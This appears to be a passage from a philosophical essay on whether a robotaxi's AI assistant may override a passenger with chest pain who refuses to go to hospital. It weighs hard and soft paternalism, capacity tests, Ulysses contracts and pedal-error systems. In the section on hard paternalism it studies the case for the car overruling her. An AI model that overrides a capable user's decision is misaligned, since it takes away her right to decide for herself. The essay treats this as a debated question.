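The case is harder if she ticked the box because her father died insisting that his heart attack was indigestion, and she knows she would do the same. When she now says "take me home", it is no longer obvious whether respecting her autonomy means following her earlier decision or her present one. Mill would not let anyone sell himself into slavery, because he thought freedom does not include the freedom to give it up, but someone who agrees in advance to one trip to hospital gives up far less. The best reply for a defender of her refusal is that the assistant should remind her of what she chose and why, and then do what she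 says, although she may still die just as she predicted.

It is better to ask her once the pain starts than years before, and unlike Steve, she has time to answer. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a procedure for machines in general. A machine that declines an order must give its reasons, with a safety analysis if the reason is safety. The user can then override it by showing that she has the authority and accepting liability. This would be allowed when only the user is in danger, but not when the override would endanger bystanders.

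Elsewhere Slavkovik and colleagues seem to contradict this. They write that a user should have no choice if obeying her would lead to direct serious harm to her or anyone else. One of their examples is a robot guide dog whose blind owner says "go" as a driver runs a red light. The two passages may be compatible, because the owner does not know about the car and there is no time to explain. The woman in the robotaxi knows about her pain and has time to hear the risks, so the rule that lets the user override fits her better. But they wrote a position paper and did not test the procedure on anyone.

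### What automated driving does for autonomy

Santoni de Sio and Fossa also doubt that preset preferences give a user enough control to respect her autonomy, because if a car does all the driving, she can influence its manoeuvres only indirectly. But manoeuvres are only part of their account. They distinguish three ways in which automated driving affects a person's autonomy, which it can increase as well as reduce.

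One argument is that drivers express their values in decisions such as how much room to leave a cyclist or how to behave at a pedestrian crossing, and automation takes those decisions away from them. Santoni de Sio and Fossa think this is a reason to favour cars that share control with a driver. The argument barely applies to robotaxi passengers, who gave up those decisions when they got in.

Mobility also lets people live as they choose. Full automation can help with this, especially for people whose impairments keep them from driving. Others could use the travel time as they like, or live further from work. Overrides would burden people who cannot drive the most, because many of them are likely to fall ill on a ride and have few other ways to travel.

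The last kind of autonomy Santoni de Sio and Fossa discuss is political, meaning a say in how a society plans its transport. They argue that crash rules distribute risk among the public, so a parliament or government should probably set them instead of individual car users. Because this argument depends on the effects on other people, it would not entitle a city's voters to have a robotaxi take a passenger with chest pain to hospital against her will when she is risking only her own life. The public could reasonably decide what the assistant must tell her and how hard it should try to persuade her.

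### Whether a ride is like treatment

The argument so far has treated a trip to hospital as if it were medical treatment, but a surgeon cuts into a patient's body, while a car only carries its passenger across town. When she arrives, she can still refuse to let anyone examine her. Someone could therefore say that the detour delays her by half an hour but leaves her right to refuse treatment intact.

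A defender of the passenger's refusal can answer that the right to refuse treatment covers more than procedures that break the skin. Doctors may not take a capable woman from her home for a scan she has declined, or keep her on a ward overnight against her will. Mill's principle is broader still, and covers where she goes as well as what happens to her body.

The detour might still do some good. She may agree to a heart tracing once a nurse is standing in front of her, and if her heart stops, help will be nearby. The defender therefore has to argue that a chance of changing her mind does not entitle the company to take her there. Doctors could use the same chance to justify keeping any patient who refuses treatment for another hour, and medical ethics does not permit that. Redirecting passengers could also backfire. If people learn that mentioning chest pain means being taken somewhere else,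 some will keep quiet about it, and the assistant will be unable to warn them. No one knows how many would do so.

Another difference is that a hospital patient usually refuses after a doctor has examined her. The woman in the car has heard only that her pain might be serious, so her refusal is less informed, but people turn down examinations as well as treatments. The closest medical comparison is a paramedic at a patient's door, who explains the danger, urges her to go to hospital, and leaves without her if she is capable and still refuses.

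### Whether declining an order imposes anything

A capable patient's right to refuse an operation does not entitle her to order a surgeon to perform one. A passenger who says "Take me home" is partly refusing the hospital and partly requesting a ride. The company could accept the refusal and decline the request by stopping the car, unlocking the doors and offering to call an ambulance, which strictly speaking would not force anything on her.

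This is the best argument that a right to refuse does not entitle her to be driven home. But the company agreed to carry her, and she got in on that understanding. If it makes her choose between the hospital and the pavement, late in the evening and with chest pain, it puts pressure on her that she would not otherwise face. If she then picks the hospital, her choice is hardly voluntary by the standard of informed consent. The company is entitled to stop because the car is faulty or the road is closed, but if it stops to make her accept treatment, it is using her dependence on the car to get round her refusal.

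How much she asks of others also matters. The man who wanted his ICD out needed a surgeon to operate, and a surgeon might object to that. Switching the device off would have required less of the staff. The woman who set out for home asks for even less, since the car will take her there unless somebody intervenes. If she set out for the hospital and changes her mind, she asks only for a new destination, which Waymo lets any rider choose. On this view, the company should treat her the same in both cases.

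### "Take me home"

The woman has said clearly that she wants to go home. The assistant should ask what she feels and tell her that it could be a heart attack, the hospital is, say, six minutes away, and an ambulance could meet her on the way or at her door. If she still wants to go home and nothing suggests she is confused, the car takes her there. The assistant can stay on the line and ask again if the pain gets worse. Inventing a road closure near her street would be worse than openly trying to persuade her, because it would take away information she needs to decide.

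Calling 911 after she has said not to is harder to judge. An ambulance sent to her house does not move her against her will, and she can send the crew away. But by calling, the assistant tells strangers about her health and ignores part of what she said, so someone who thinks her refusal is final should object to the call while she is awake and answering. If she stops answering, the assistant could normally presume her consent and call at once.

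By that time the car may have passed the hospital. Some passengers who insist on going home will die when a detour would have saved them. A defender of this view has to accept that, as doctors do when a capable patient refuses a blood transfusion. If such a passenger died, the company could truthfully tell her family that it had warned her, offered her an ambulance and done as she asked, but they might still want to know why the car drove her past an emergency department.

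## The view that the car should save life even against a capable refusal

A hard paternalist would say the car should have stopped at the emergency department. On this view, the woman's refusal and her anger at being taken somewhere she did not ask to go both matter, but her life matters more, even if she understood everything the assistant told her.

Much of the case for this view comes from the philosopher Sarah Conly. In *Against Autonomy* (2013), she defends laws that force people to do what is good for them, such as a ban on cigarettes. Critics usually object that these laws fail to respect adults as rational agents who can run their own lives. Conly replies that psychologists and behavioural economists have found people to be much less rational than this objection assumes, and in predictable ways. Smokers have heard the warnings, and most wish they had never started. More education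 does not help them much, because they already know the facts but haven't really taken them in.

Conly's simplest example is a man about to swallow antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he refuses to believe a warning, she would grab his arm, and she thinks it would be cruel to respect his judgement and let him drink. She regards many everyday choices as essentially the same, because an error in thinking is about to make someone lose something he values. Denbow (2014), in a review of the book, calls her position "means-only paternalism", since the government would only help people reach the goals they already have. The woman with chest pain presumably wants to see her child grow up. If she insists on going home because she cannot quite believe that she might be dying, by Conly's reasoning a detour would serve her aims better than going home would.

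Unlike Conly's argument, Arneson's in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* doesn't depend on the woman making a mistake. Arneson starts from the fact that people can violate any right to a greater or lesser degree. Stealing a spare shirt button violates the owner's property rights, but the owner loses almost nothing. Likewise, a seat-belt rule and a theocracy that dictates how everyone must live both override people for their own good, but the seat-belt rule barely affects their control over their lives. Arneson thinks it is "fanaticism" to refuse a slight interference that does enormous good.

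Death also differs from most bad outcomes because nobody can undo it. If the car takes the woman to hospital and her pain turns out to be indigestion, she can still go home, complain and never use the company again. It can therefore make sense to risk a needless detour even when she is much more likely to have indigestion than to die if taken home.

Joel Feinberg, whom Arneson criticises, draws a more cautious conclusion from irreversibility. He thinks the worse and more permanent the possible harm, the more voluntary a choice must be before others have to respect it, but they must still respect a choice that meets this higher standard. A hard paternalist would override even that choice. Irreversibility alone cannot justify doing so, because it would also justify banning off-piste skiing. Overriding a refusal can also cause a permanent loss, as when a woman with a few weeks to live has to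 spend one of her last lucid evenings in a hospital corridor.

### The premise that carries the weight

Put together, the argument for overruling the woman runs as follows:

1. Capable, well-informed people predictably make some choices that defeat their own aims.
2. Refusing to go to hospital with chest pain is often such a choice.
3. Death is permanent, while a detour costs the passenger little.
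4. A capable person's right to decide about her own life can give way to her own good, if the interference is slight and the good is great enough.
5. Overruling passengers like her would do them more good than harm overall.
6. So the car should take her to hospital.

The argument depends most on its fourth premise, since Mill's followers could accept all the others and still have the car take her home. The arithmetic is not the main obstacle, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose one in ten passengers who refuse is having a heart attack, half of those agree to treatment once they reach the hospital, and treatment saves one in ten of those who agree from dying at home. Out of 200 detours, 20 passengers are having heart attacks, 10 accept treatment and one is saved. If each detour takes half an hour, the company takes 100 hours of its passengers' time to save one life. Most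 people would consider that worthwhile, so anyone who rejects the detour has to object to trading passengers' time for a life at all or find harms that the calculation leaves out.

Doctors object to the bargaining, since they may not give a capable patient even a quick injection against her will. Gerald Dworkin presses this point in his review of Conly's *Against Autonomy*. He lists people who knowingly put something else ahead of their health, including cancer patients who turn down chemotherapy to preserve their fertility and Justice Jackson, who ignored warnings that his work would shorten his life. Dworkin does not see how someone who judges everything by its consequences can justify an absolute right to make such choices.

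A hard paternalist could say that medicine is wrong to give patients an absolute right to refuse treatment. She could say, more plausibly, that this right has good consequences in medicine because patients trust doctors who cannot force treatment on them. But that answer is awkward for her, since passengers may need the same assurance before they will tell a robotaxi company that they feel ill.

People also object that paternalism is insulting. According to *Paternalistic persuasion*, some theorists think its main fault is that the paternalist looks down on the other person as though she were a child. Conly has a good reply, which is that the weaknesses she describes are common to everyone, including lawmakers, so a rule for all passengers would not single anyone out as stupid. Her reply does not address the complaint that the car is taking the woman somewhere she has refused to go.

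### Seat belts and suicide

Defenders often note that most people accept seat-belt laws, even for competent adults. But these laws have other justifications. In a crash, an unbelted passenger can be thrown into the person in front of her, and other people may have to pay for her care. Many people who leave the belt off have forgotten it or think the trip is too short to matter, so requiring it doesn't override a considered choice.

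Seat belt laws look like hard paternalism only when applied to someone who is alone in the car, pays her own medical bills, knows the risk and still dislikes belts. The laws usually cover her too, but even this can be defended without hard paternalism, because a police officer at the roadside cannot find out which drivers have thought about the risk, and a rule that exempted those who had would be useless. A robotaxi company can find out more, since its assistant is already talking to the passenger and can ask for her reasons. Wearing a belt also leaves her journey as she planned it. Seat belt laws are therefore a better precedent for a car that will not set off until its passengers buckle up than for one that changes their destination.

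Suicide intervention looks like a closer precedent, because it overrides a refusal to save a life. In Arneson's example, a man wants to jump off a roof and his brother could hold him back. Nearly everyone would want the brother to stop him, but most probably assume the man is in a crisis that will pass. Their reaction is evidence for hard paternalism only if they would still want him stopped after learning he had thought calmly about jumping for a year.

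Emergency doctors regularly see patients who refuse life-saving treatment and seem capable of making that decision. In *Do Suicide Attempters Have a Right Not to Be Stabilized in an Emergency?*, Tarasenko-Struc describes a 75-year-old retired bricklayer who has cut his wrist. He wakes after a blood transfusion, is alert, and calmly refuses further treatment because he has no one and nothing to live for. His doctors think he has the capacity to refuse. The standard of care in the United States is still to stabilise him, meaning to treat him until he is out of immediate danger.

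This sounds like hard paternalism, but the usual reasons for it concern doubts about the patient's choice. Severe depression can stop people appreciating what a refusal would mean, blood loss can confuse them, and a proper assessment takes time they may not have. Many suicide attempts are also impulsive. In a survey of survivors that Tarasenko-Struc cites, about 71% had deliberated for an hour or less. In another study, about 78% of survivors did not regret being alive on the whole. Both figures leave out people who died, who may have been more determined. Tarasenko-Struc concludes that doctors should generally stabilise such patients when in doubt, but that some patients have a right to refuse, usually based partly on a right against bodily invasion.

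A detour does not invade anyone's body, so it should be easier to justify than emergency surgery, which gives the hard paternalist some support. But Dresser notes in *Suicide Attempts and Treatment Refusals* that American law lets competent patients refuse life-sustaining treatment while allowing clinicians to intervene in ordinary suicides. The woman in the robotaxi is not trying to die, so her refusal is like those patients' refusals. The assistant also has several minutes to find out whether she means it, and nothing suggests that she is depressed.

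### The guardian angel

Some engineers have made a similar claim about cars. In *Designing a Guardian Angel* (2018), Maurer, Erbach and colleagues write that a car that detects a threat and can work out how to avoid it is "ethically obliged to intervene". Such an obligation is easier to attribute to the car's designers than to the car itself. The system that Maurer and colleagues tested in a driving simulator was meant for manual driving, when the driver makes a sudden mistake and the car has no time to warn them.

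Suppose a driver pulls out at a junction and does not see a police car speeding towards her. She wants to get across without a crash, so a car that brakes for her is doing what she wants. The braking also protects the police officers, which is enough to justify it under Mill's harm principle. The car may well have better information than she does, since its radar can detect things in fog that she cannot see.

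None of this is true of the passenger with chest pain. She has heard the warning and answered it, her refusal endangers nobody else, and the car's sensors can't detect a blocked artery. The engineers also state their claim as an opening premise and don't argue for it, so it gives no reason why her considered refusal should count for less than her life. To extend the claim from a driver's slip to a passenger's decision, a designer would have to assume that the passenger's own good can override her right to decide.

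The guardian angel idea has a use in a robotaxi. If a passenger reaches for the door handle as a lorry is about to pass, the car could keep the door shut for two seconds and tell her why. This restrains her, but she almost certainly did not mean to step in front of the lorry. If she still wants to get out once it has passed, the door should open.

### When a rule covers a whole fleet

A taxi driver who wrongly takes someone to hospital makes one mistake, but a robotaxi company's bad rule is repeated by every car in its fleet. A man with panic attacks might feel his chest tighten about once a month and know from several hospital visits that his heart is sound. A driver who took him regularly would learn this after the first scare. A rule that sends every passenger with chest pain to hospital would send him there whenever he had an attack in the car.

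The reply is that a company can correct a bad rule in every car as quickly as it introduced it. For example, it could let the man add his history to his account. But the company has to discover the mistake first. It will hear from passengers who resent a needless trip, but not from those who felt ill and said nothing because they knew about the rule. Some of them may die at home without anyone connecting their deaths with the rule.

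Such silence could cancel out the rule's benefits, even if the loss of trust were fairly small. Suppose 1,000 passengers with chest pain would tell the assistant if they knew the choice was theirs, and 900 of them would agree to go to hospital once warned. Overruling the other 100 gets at most 100 more people there. If fear of the rule keeps more than 100 of the 900 quiet, about one in nine, and they go home instead, fewer people reach hospital than before. The passengers who would refuse are also the most likely to hide their symptoms. If half of them do, the rule gets at most 50 more people to hospital, and it does harm if more than about one in 18 of the others keep quiet. These numbers are also invented, and they assume that all the passengers are equally likely to be seriously ill.

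People have got round a car's protections before. Many American cars of the 1974 model year would not start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Owners disconnected the device, and Congress soon barred regulators from requiring it. A passenger cannot rewire a robotaxi, but she can say that she feels fine or ask to get out at the next corner. Some people, though, might prefer a car that would overrule them. A hard paternalist can fairly say that a trial would settle how many people would react each way, but until someone runs one, the paternalist is assuming that the rule does more good than harm.

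### What the passenger pays

The figure of 100 hours for a life counts only time, but the woman may also get a large bill from the emergency department for a visit she refused. The obvious solution is for whoever imposes the detour to pay the bill.

Money cannot make up for exposure in the same way. The woman may work at that hospital, or her violent former husband may. Conly is not very worried about officials learning private facts, because officials are outside a person's social circle, but in this case the woman might well meet people she knows. Gründel (2014), in another review of *Against Autonomy*, finds Conly's treatment of privacy unconvincing.

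She may also get treatment she does not want. In theory she can refuse it when she arrives, but *Beyond Misguided Paternalism* (Malloy, 1998) found that American health care providers often ignored patients' requests to forgo life-extending procedures, and that courts gave those patients little remedy. Practice may have improved since then, and a woman who is awake and arguing is harder to ignore than one on a ventilator. But if she loses consciousness in the waiting room, the staff may never learn what she told the assistant. The company would then share responsibility for the treatment they gave her, because it took her there and did not pass on her refusal.

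A company may also have its own reasons for the detour. If a passenger dies after its car drove her past a hospital, her family may sue, so its lawyers might favour taking everyone with chest pain to hospital and presenting this as care. *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications* recounts Mill's fear that people with power to protect others would abuse it or misjudge what was good for them, and a company that fears lawsuits could easily do both. A hard paternalist may answer that a rule that saves lives is good whatever the company's motives. This is true if someone outside the company has checked the rule, but fear of lawsuits could just as easily lead the company to protect itself by ending the ride and leaving sick passengers on the pavement.

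Conly's position avoids part of this problem. She argues for laws passed by an elected government, and does not want individuals to interfere with one another. She would also aim those laws at suppliers, banning cigarette production instead of punishing smokers. The equivalent here would be a law that required robotaxi companies to divert to a hospital in certain cases, and penalized only the companies for breaking it. Her argument gives less support to a company that adopts the same policy on its own.

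### "Take me home" again

Denbow and Gründel both report that Conly sets four tests for a paternalistic law. The law must help people achieve their own long-term goals, it must work, its benefits must outweigh its drawbacks, and it must be the most efficient way to get the result.

If the woman has a child at home and thinks she is too young for a heart attack, the detour probably passes the first test. If she has incurable cancer and has decided to stay out of hospitals, it fails, and even by Conly's argument the car should take her home. Many passengers want both to live a long time and to avoid a night on a ward, and the company would have to decide how much each wish should count. *Coercive paternalism and back-door perfectionism* warns against assuming that anyone who risks her health has weighed her values wrongly. The woman may simply mind hospitals more than the people who wrote the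 rule do.

The second test creates a dilemma because a detour is a slight interference only if she is free to leave when the doors open, and then it saves her only if she changes her mind. To be sure of saving her, someone would have to keep her there and treat her by force, which is not a slight interference. Arneson's argument for small interferences therefore supports driving her to the entrance but not locking the car.

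The detour does worst on the last test, because an ambulance crew could meet her at her door with equipment that can detect many heart attacks, and she might let them in even though she would not go to hospital. The detour looks better if the hospital is six minutes away and the nearest crew is forty. A hard paternalist should therefore want the assistant to try to persuade her and offer an ambulance first, and to overrule her only when the danger is plain and no other help will reach her in time.

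Suppose the assistant asks her once more why she wants to go home, and she says, "It's only indigestion. I'd go if I thought it was my heart." Her reason now rests on a belief that may be false, so even someone who rejects hard paternalism altogether might think the car should not act on it.

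## The view that only an impaired or mistaken choice may be overruled

The woman's answer gives a soft paternalist a reason to question her choice. She may be wrong that "it's only indigestion," and she says "I'd go if I thought it was my heart." But the assistant doesn't know that she is wrong, so soft paternalists let the car interfere only for as long as it takes to tell her what she may not know and find out whether the choice is really hers. After that, the car has to do as she says, even if she is still choosing badly.

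### Mill's bridge

The idea goes back to Mill's example in *On Liberty* of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, anyone may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because liberty means doing what one wants and he does not want to fall into the river.

Mill adds that if the man is in danger but not certain to be harmed, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is good enough, so others may warn him but not stop him. Mill makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

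Chest pain signals a danger of harm, not a certainty, and a robotaxi company has time to give a warning. By Mill's own wording, then, the assistant may only warn the woman, provided she is calm enough to think. Later soft paternalists allow a little more. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes the philosopher Joel Feinberg's conclusion that the state may prevent people from harming themselves when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when it has to step in briefly to find out whether their conduct is voluntary.

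Stepping in briefly may not delay the woman at all. If her home and the hospital lie in the same direction for the next mile, the assistant can ask questions until the car reaches the turning. If her answers are still unclear by then, the car can wait at the kerb for two or three minutes with its doors unlocked. The company should fix that limit in advance, because an assistant who can keep asking until she gives the right answer is not really letting her decide.

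### What makes a choice voluntary

Feinberg worked out the idea of a voluntary choice most fully in *Harm to Self* (1986), a book on the moral limits of the criminal law. On his account, a choice is fully voluntary if the person is competent, nobody has coerced or manipulated her, she is not ignorant or mistaken about the relevant facts, and nothing is temporarily distorting her judgement. Fatigue, agitation, strong passion, drugs, pain and severe time pressure can distort it. Malm (2005) explains in *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* that, on this view, the state may not coerce a competent person for her own good when her choice is voluntary and concerns only herself. Feinberg was writing about legislatures, but a taxi company surely has no more authority over an adult than a legislature does.

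If the assistant applied this list strictly, the woman could not refuse anything. She is in pain, probably tired and frightened, and has only a few minutes to decide, as would almost anyone who falls ill in a taxi. Feinberg avoids this result by requiring only that a choice be voluntary enough for what is at stake. Someone who is tired can still order another drink, for example, but should not agree to give up a kidney.

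That leaves the assistant to decide how much pain or fear is too much. Two passengers who differ only slightly in how frightened they are could fall on opposite sides of the line, and only one would keep full authority over her life. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* calls soft paternalism "morally uncontroversial", which is fair when a man doesn't know the bridge is unsafe, but less obviously fair when outsiders decide which states of mind disqualify a person from choosing. Feinberg's larger case against paternalism once convinced Russ Shafer-Landau, but he writes in *Liberalism and Paternalism* (2005) that he is now less sure.

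The mistake the woman may be making is easier to deal with. Nobody in the car knows whether she has indigestion, so nobody can tell her she is wrong about that. But if she thinks there is no chance that it is her heart, she is wrong about the odds, whatever the cause turns out to be. The assistant can correct this by telling her that people often cannot tell the two apart by how they feel. If she replies, "Then I'll take the chance," her choice no longer rests on a false belief, and it was an informed choice even if she has a heart attack an hour later.

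### Four questions from a distance

Doctors have a more practical test than Feinberg's list. According to *Assisted dying requests from people in detention*, a literature review on a much graver decision than a taxi ride, there is broad agreement on the four abilities that make up decision-making capacity. Most legal systems also presume that an adult has capacity unless there is evidence against it. The assistant could check each ability with a question:

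- Understanding: can she say in her own words that the pain might come from her heart and that the hospital is six minutes away?
- Appreciation: does she accept that this may be true of her, and not only of other people?
- Reasoning: can she explain how going home fits with what she cares about?
- Expressing a choice: does she give the same answer when the assistant asks again two minutes later?

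The woman who gives a clear refusal would pass if she said, "I know it could be my heart, but my son is alone and I've had this before." She would pass even if the assistant didn't think this was a good reason.

Two court cases about gangrene illustrate appreciation, the hardest of the four to judge. In 1978, Tennessee judges found that Mary Northern, a 72-year-old who refused to have her gangrenous feet amputated, could not make that decision. She was lucid about other things but insisted that her feet were merely dirty. In 1993, an English judge upheld a similar refusal by a patient in a secure hospital who had paranoid schizophrenia and believed he had been a great doctor. His delusions did not count against him because they were not about the decision, and he understood and believed what the surgeons told him about his foot.

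A passenger who says "I can't be having a heart attack, I'm thirty-four" has made an ordinary mistake, and the assistant should correct it. Her case becomes like Northern's, with her appreciation in doubt, only if she cannot take in the correction.

The slurred refusal needs a different kind of checking. The woman may be drunk or having a stroke, or her speech may have been slurred since a stroke years ago. The assistant should let her answer by tapping the screen, and could ask her to smile and raise both arms, a common quick check for stroke. If one side of her face droops, she needs to know, and the assistant has a reason to call 911 while they keep talking. A stroke can also damage language, so she may say "home" when she means "hospital". If she taps "hospital", the car should not hold her to what she said.

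If she taps "home" twice and answers the other questions sensibly, her slurred speech is no longer a reason to overrule her. If she gives an address she left ten years ago, or thinks she is already in her kitchen, the assistant has good evidence that she cannot make this decision now. Even then, the car should usually stop somewhere accessible and wait for an ambulance, because the assistant can't examine her as a paramedic can.

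### Whether higher stakes demand more capacity

If the woman says "hospital" in the same slurred voice, the car takes her there without anyone asking whether she is capable of choosing it, but if she says "home", she has to answer questions and may fail them. Many doctors and lawyers accept this difference. According to the review on detention, legal and medical requirements tend to rise as an intervention becomes more severe and its consequences last longer.

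Critics of this sliding standard point out that both answers concern the same facts, so it is odd to say she can competently agree but not refuse. A right to decide means little if she keeps it only while she agrees with the doctor. Defenders reply that wrongly accepting her refusal is more dangerous than wrongly accepting her agreement. If she is confused and goes to hospital, a doctor will examine her, but if she goes home, she may die. The more careful defenders require the same abilities for either answer, but say others must be surer that she has them before accepting a refusal.

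That version can still abolish her right to refuse. Let *q* be the probability that she lacks capacity, *W* the harm of obeying her if she does, and *V* the wrong of overruling her if she doesn't. Weighing the two errors favours overruling her whenever

*qW* > (1 − *q*)*V*, which is the same as *q* > *V*/(*V* + *W*).

If letting a confused woman go home to die is 99 times as bad as forcing a detour on a capable one, the car should overrule a passenger whenever the chance that she is confused is above 1%. No one can be 99% sure that a stranger is capable after talking to her for three minutes through a car's speakers. The car would then overrule nearly everyone who refuses urgent care, which is the result the hard paternalist wanted.

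A soft paternalist can prevent this by checking more carefully when the stakes are higher, without lowering the amount of doubt needed to overrule someone. When a life may be at risk, the assistant should ask more questions, bring a nurse into the call and give the passenger more time. If no positive sign of incapacity turns up, her refusal stands even though some doubt remains. As a result, some passengers whose incapacity nobody noticed will die.

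### The wrong pedal

Sometimes a person gives a command she does not mean. A driver who wants to brake may press the accelerator by mistake, then press harder when the car surges forward. A system that cuts the power gives her what she wanted, as Mill's officer did for the man on the bridge.

There is rarely time to warn a driver who presses the wrong pedal. In *Identifying Pedal Misapplication Behavior using Event Data Recorders*, Smith, Sherony and colleagues found from crash-recorder data that in over half of the pedal errors the driver was less than two seconds from a collision. More than a quarter of the drivers had pushed the accelerator at least 99% of the way down.

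UN Regulation No. 175, which entered into force on 23 June 2025 according to a notice from the United Nations (2025), sets a standard for systems that step in when a driver presses the accelerator by mistake. Japan proposed it because older drivers there are eight times more likely than others to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'*. *Overview of the International Standard on Acceleration Control for Pedal Error (R175-01)*, from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), describes the test. The car stands 1.0 or 1.5 metres from a vehicle, a wall or a pedestrian, and the tester pushes the accelerator to the floor. The car passes if it does not hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30% slower than it would have without the system.

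Hardly anyone floors the accelerator on purpose with a wall a metre ahead, so it is fairly safe to assume that a driver who does so has made a mistake. SoraNews24's *All cars in Japan to have systems preventing accidents* (2025) reports that the Japanese systems limit acceleration unless there are signs that the driver intends it, such as having just pressed the brake, used a turn signal or started uphill. Japan will require these systems on new cars with automatic transmissions from September 2028.

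A narrow trigger misses many real mistakes. Ekambaram, Frox and colleagues (2023), in *Pedal Misapplication Study*, analysed 43 British crashes and found that about 49% happened as the car was first starting up, so a system that intervened only then would miss about half. Transport Canada (2026) examined recorder data from 14 crashes and concluded that none would have required a system to intervene under the current criteria. In its account of an earlier Canadian presentation on 14 such crashes, GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, says that "only a few" would have triggered intervention. The two accounts differ, but both imply that the criteria would not have required intervention in most of the crashes.

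Toyota has tried to catch more pedal errors with a function that can act even when there is no obstacle. Its engineers compared pedal-error crashes with data from connected cars, and left out moments when drivers needed to accelerate hard, such as when turning right or pulling away from a stop. *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication*, a study by engineers outside Toyota, used a driving simulator to examine whether the speed and force of a press could separate mistakes from normal driving. A function that acts in more situations is also more likely to hold back a driver who is accelerating to get out of a lorry's way.

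All this research is about drivers. A robotaxi passenger has no pedal, but she can still give a mistaken order. Suppose she asks to go to St Mary's hospital without knowing that its emergency department closed last year. The car has time to tell her, so the reason for acting first and explaining afterwards does not apply.

Ekambaram and colleagues also note that drivers' statements are unreliable, because many insist that they were pressing the correct pedal. A person can therefore be sincerely wrong about what she has just done. Investigators can check a driver's account of the crash against other evidence, such as camera footage, but the assistant has no comparable evidence of whether the woman's pain comes from her heart.

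### Instructions to a later self

In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs to be let go. An advance instruction meant to override a person's own later objections is called a Ulysses contract, after Odysseus's Latin name. Some people with bipolar disorder write one while they are well, asking doctors to admit them to hospital at the start of an episode even if they protest. Dutch law allows such documents.

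A passenger might have a good reason to instruct the company in advance to overrule her. For example, a woman whose father died insisting that his heart attack was indigestion knows that she would say the same, so she tells the company to take her to hospital if she does. Those who think a capable refusal is final would have the assistant remind her of the instruction and then do what she says now. A soft paternalist can also treat the instruction as evidence about whether her present choice is really hers, because she predicted what she would say and warned the company not to trust it.

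Her later "no" should still be respected if she has capacity when she says it. People change their minds for good reasons, such as a new diagnosis or a bad week on a ward, and a capable woman of thirty-eight should not be bound by what she decided at thirty-four. If she lacks capacity, the earlier instruction should be followed, provided it was meant for this situation. Odysseus is in this position because the song has taken away his ability to choose.

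The contract still matters when the assistant has asked its questions and can't tell whether the woman is capable of choosing, even though a capable passenger can always get out of it and an incapable one would get help anyway. Either course might then be what she wants, so it makes sense to follow the choice she made with a clear head. The contract can also authorise more than presumed consent would, such as driving her to hospital over her confused protests when the nearest ambulance is forty minutes away.

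She could write the test herself: "Take me to hospital unless I can tell you how my father died and why tonight is different." If she can answer, she remembers the danger and has thought about it, so the car should take her home. A box she ticked years ago while signing up for the app has none of this value. The company should ask her to describe the emergency in her own words, let her cancel the instruction whenever she is well, and have it lapse after a year or two unless she renews it.

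The reverse instruction is easier. If a passenger has written "never take me to hospital" and now says "please help me", the car should get her help, even if she seems confused. She can still refuse treatment at the hospital. If she cannot speak by then, the staff can follow what she wrote, as long as the company passes it on.

### How well people and machines detect incapacity

Soft paternalism requires telling an impaired choice from a bad one, and doctors often cannot. According to figures cited in *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, 26% of medical inpatients lack capacity, and clinicians recognise this in only 42% of them. At those rates, clinicians miss the problem in about 15 of every 100 inpatients. Even if they never judged a capable patient incapable, roughly one in six of the patients they considered capable would not be.

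*Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment* reports almost the same share of patients without capacity, 26.7%. Researchers assessed patients within 72 hours of admission to a general medical ward at a university hospital and found that 52 lacked capacity. Of these, 38 were obviously incapable because they were unconscious or had severe cognitive impairment. It took a psychiatrist to identify the other 14, who made up about 9% of the patients who were not obviously incapable. The researchers had to exclude 70 people, some because they were too unstable to assess, so the real share may have been higher.

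Robotaxi passengers are healthier than hospital inpatients, and far fewer of them will lack capacity. But a passenger with chest pain and slurred speech is more like those inpatients than most riders are, and the person assessing her is not a psychiatrist and cannot examine her.

Even experts with the same information disagree about whether a person has the capacity to decide. In *Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa*, 223 physicians in Japan, Britain and the United States judged one patient from a written description. Thirty-one thought she had full capacity, 123 thought her capacity was diminished, and 69 thought she had none. The differences between countries were not statistically significant. If assistants disagreed in the same way, whether a passenger was overruled could depend on which one took her call.

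Doctors also make the opposite mistake. Earlier research cited in *Resident Proficiency* found that they commonly equate cognitive impairment with incapacity, and assume a patient has capacity for either every decision or none. But *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* describes a review of 37 studies in which a median of 71% of psychiatric patients could make decisions about their treatment. An assistant that disregarded a passenger's choices because her account showed a psychiatric condition would usually be wrong.

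Sensors could help, but they do not measure a passenger's capacity to decide. An alcohol sensor, which American law may one day require for drivers, can only estimate how much a person has drunk. A passenger over the driving limit may still know that her chest hurts and what that could mean. A camera might detect a drooping face, but it cannot show whether she understands the car's warning. Systems that detect impaired drivers often rely on how they steer and watch the road, which a passenger doesn't do.

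A conversational AI system could ask the four questions, perhaps more consistently than a tired human assistant. Before relying on it, a company should compare its judgements with those of trained assessors who have interviewed the same people, including people with strong accents, hearing loss or speech impairments, whom the system is most likely to misjudge. Until someone has done this, the system should respond to a worrying answer by bringing a nurse or dispatcher into the call, and the answer alone should not change the car's destination.

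### When refusal counts as a symptom

Soft paternalism can turn into hard paternalism if it treats a refusal of help as proof of incapacity. Someone might reason that nobody in her right mind would refuse to go to the hospital with chest pain, so the woman who refused cannot be in her right mind. The car would then overrule her, supposedly because her choice was not voluntary, and no refusal could succeed.

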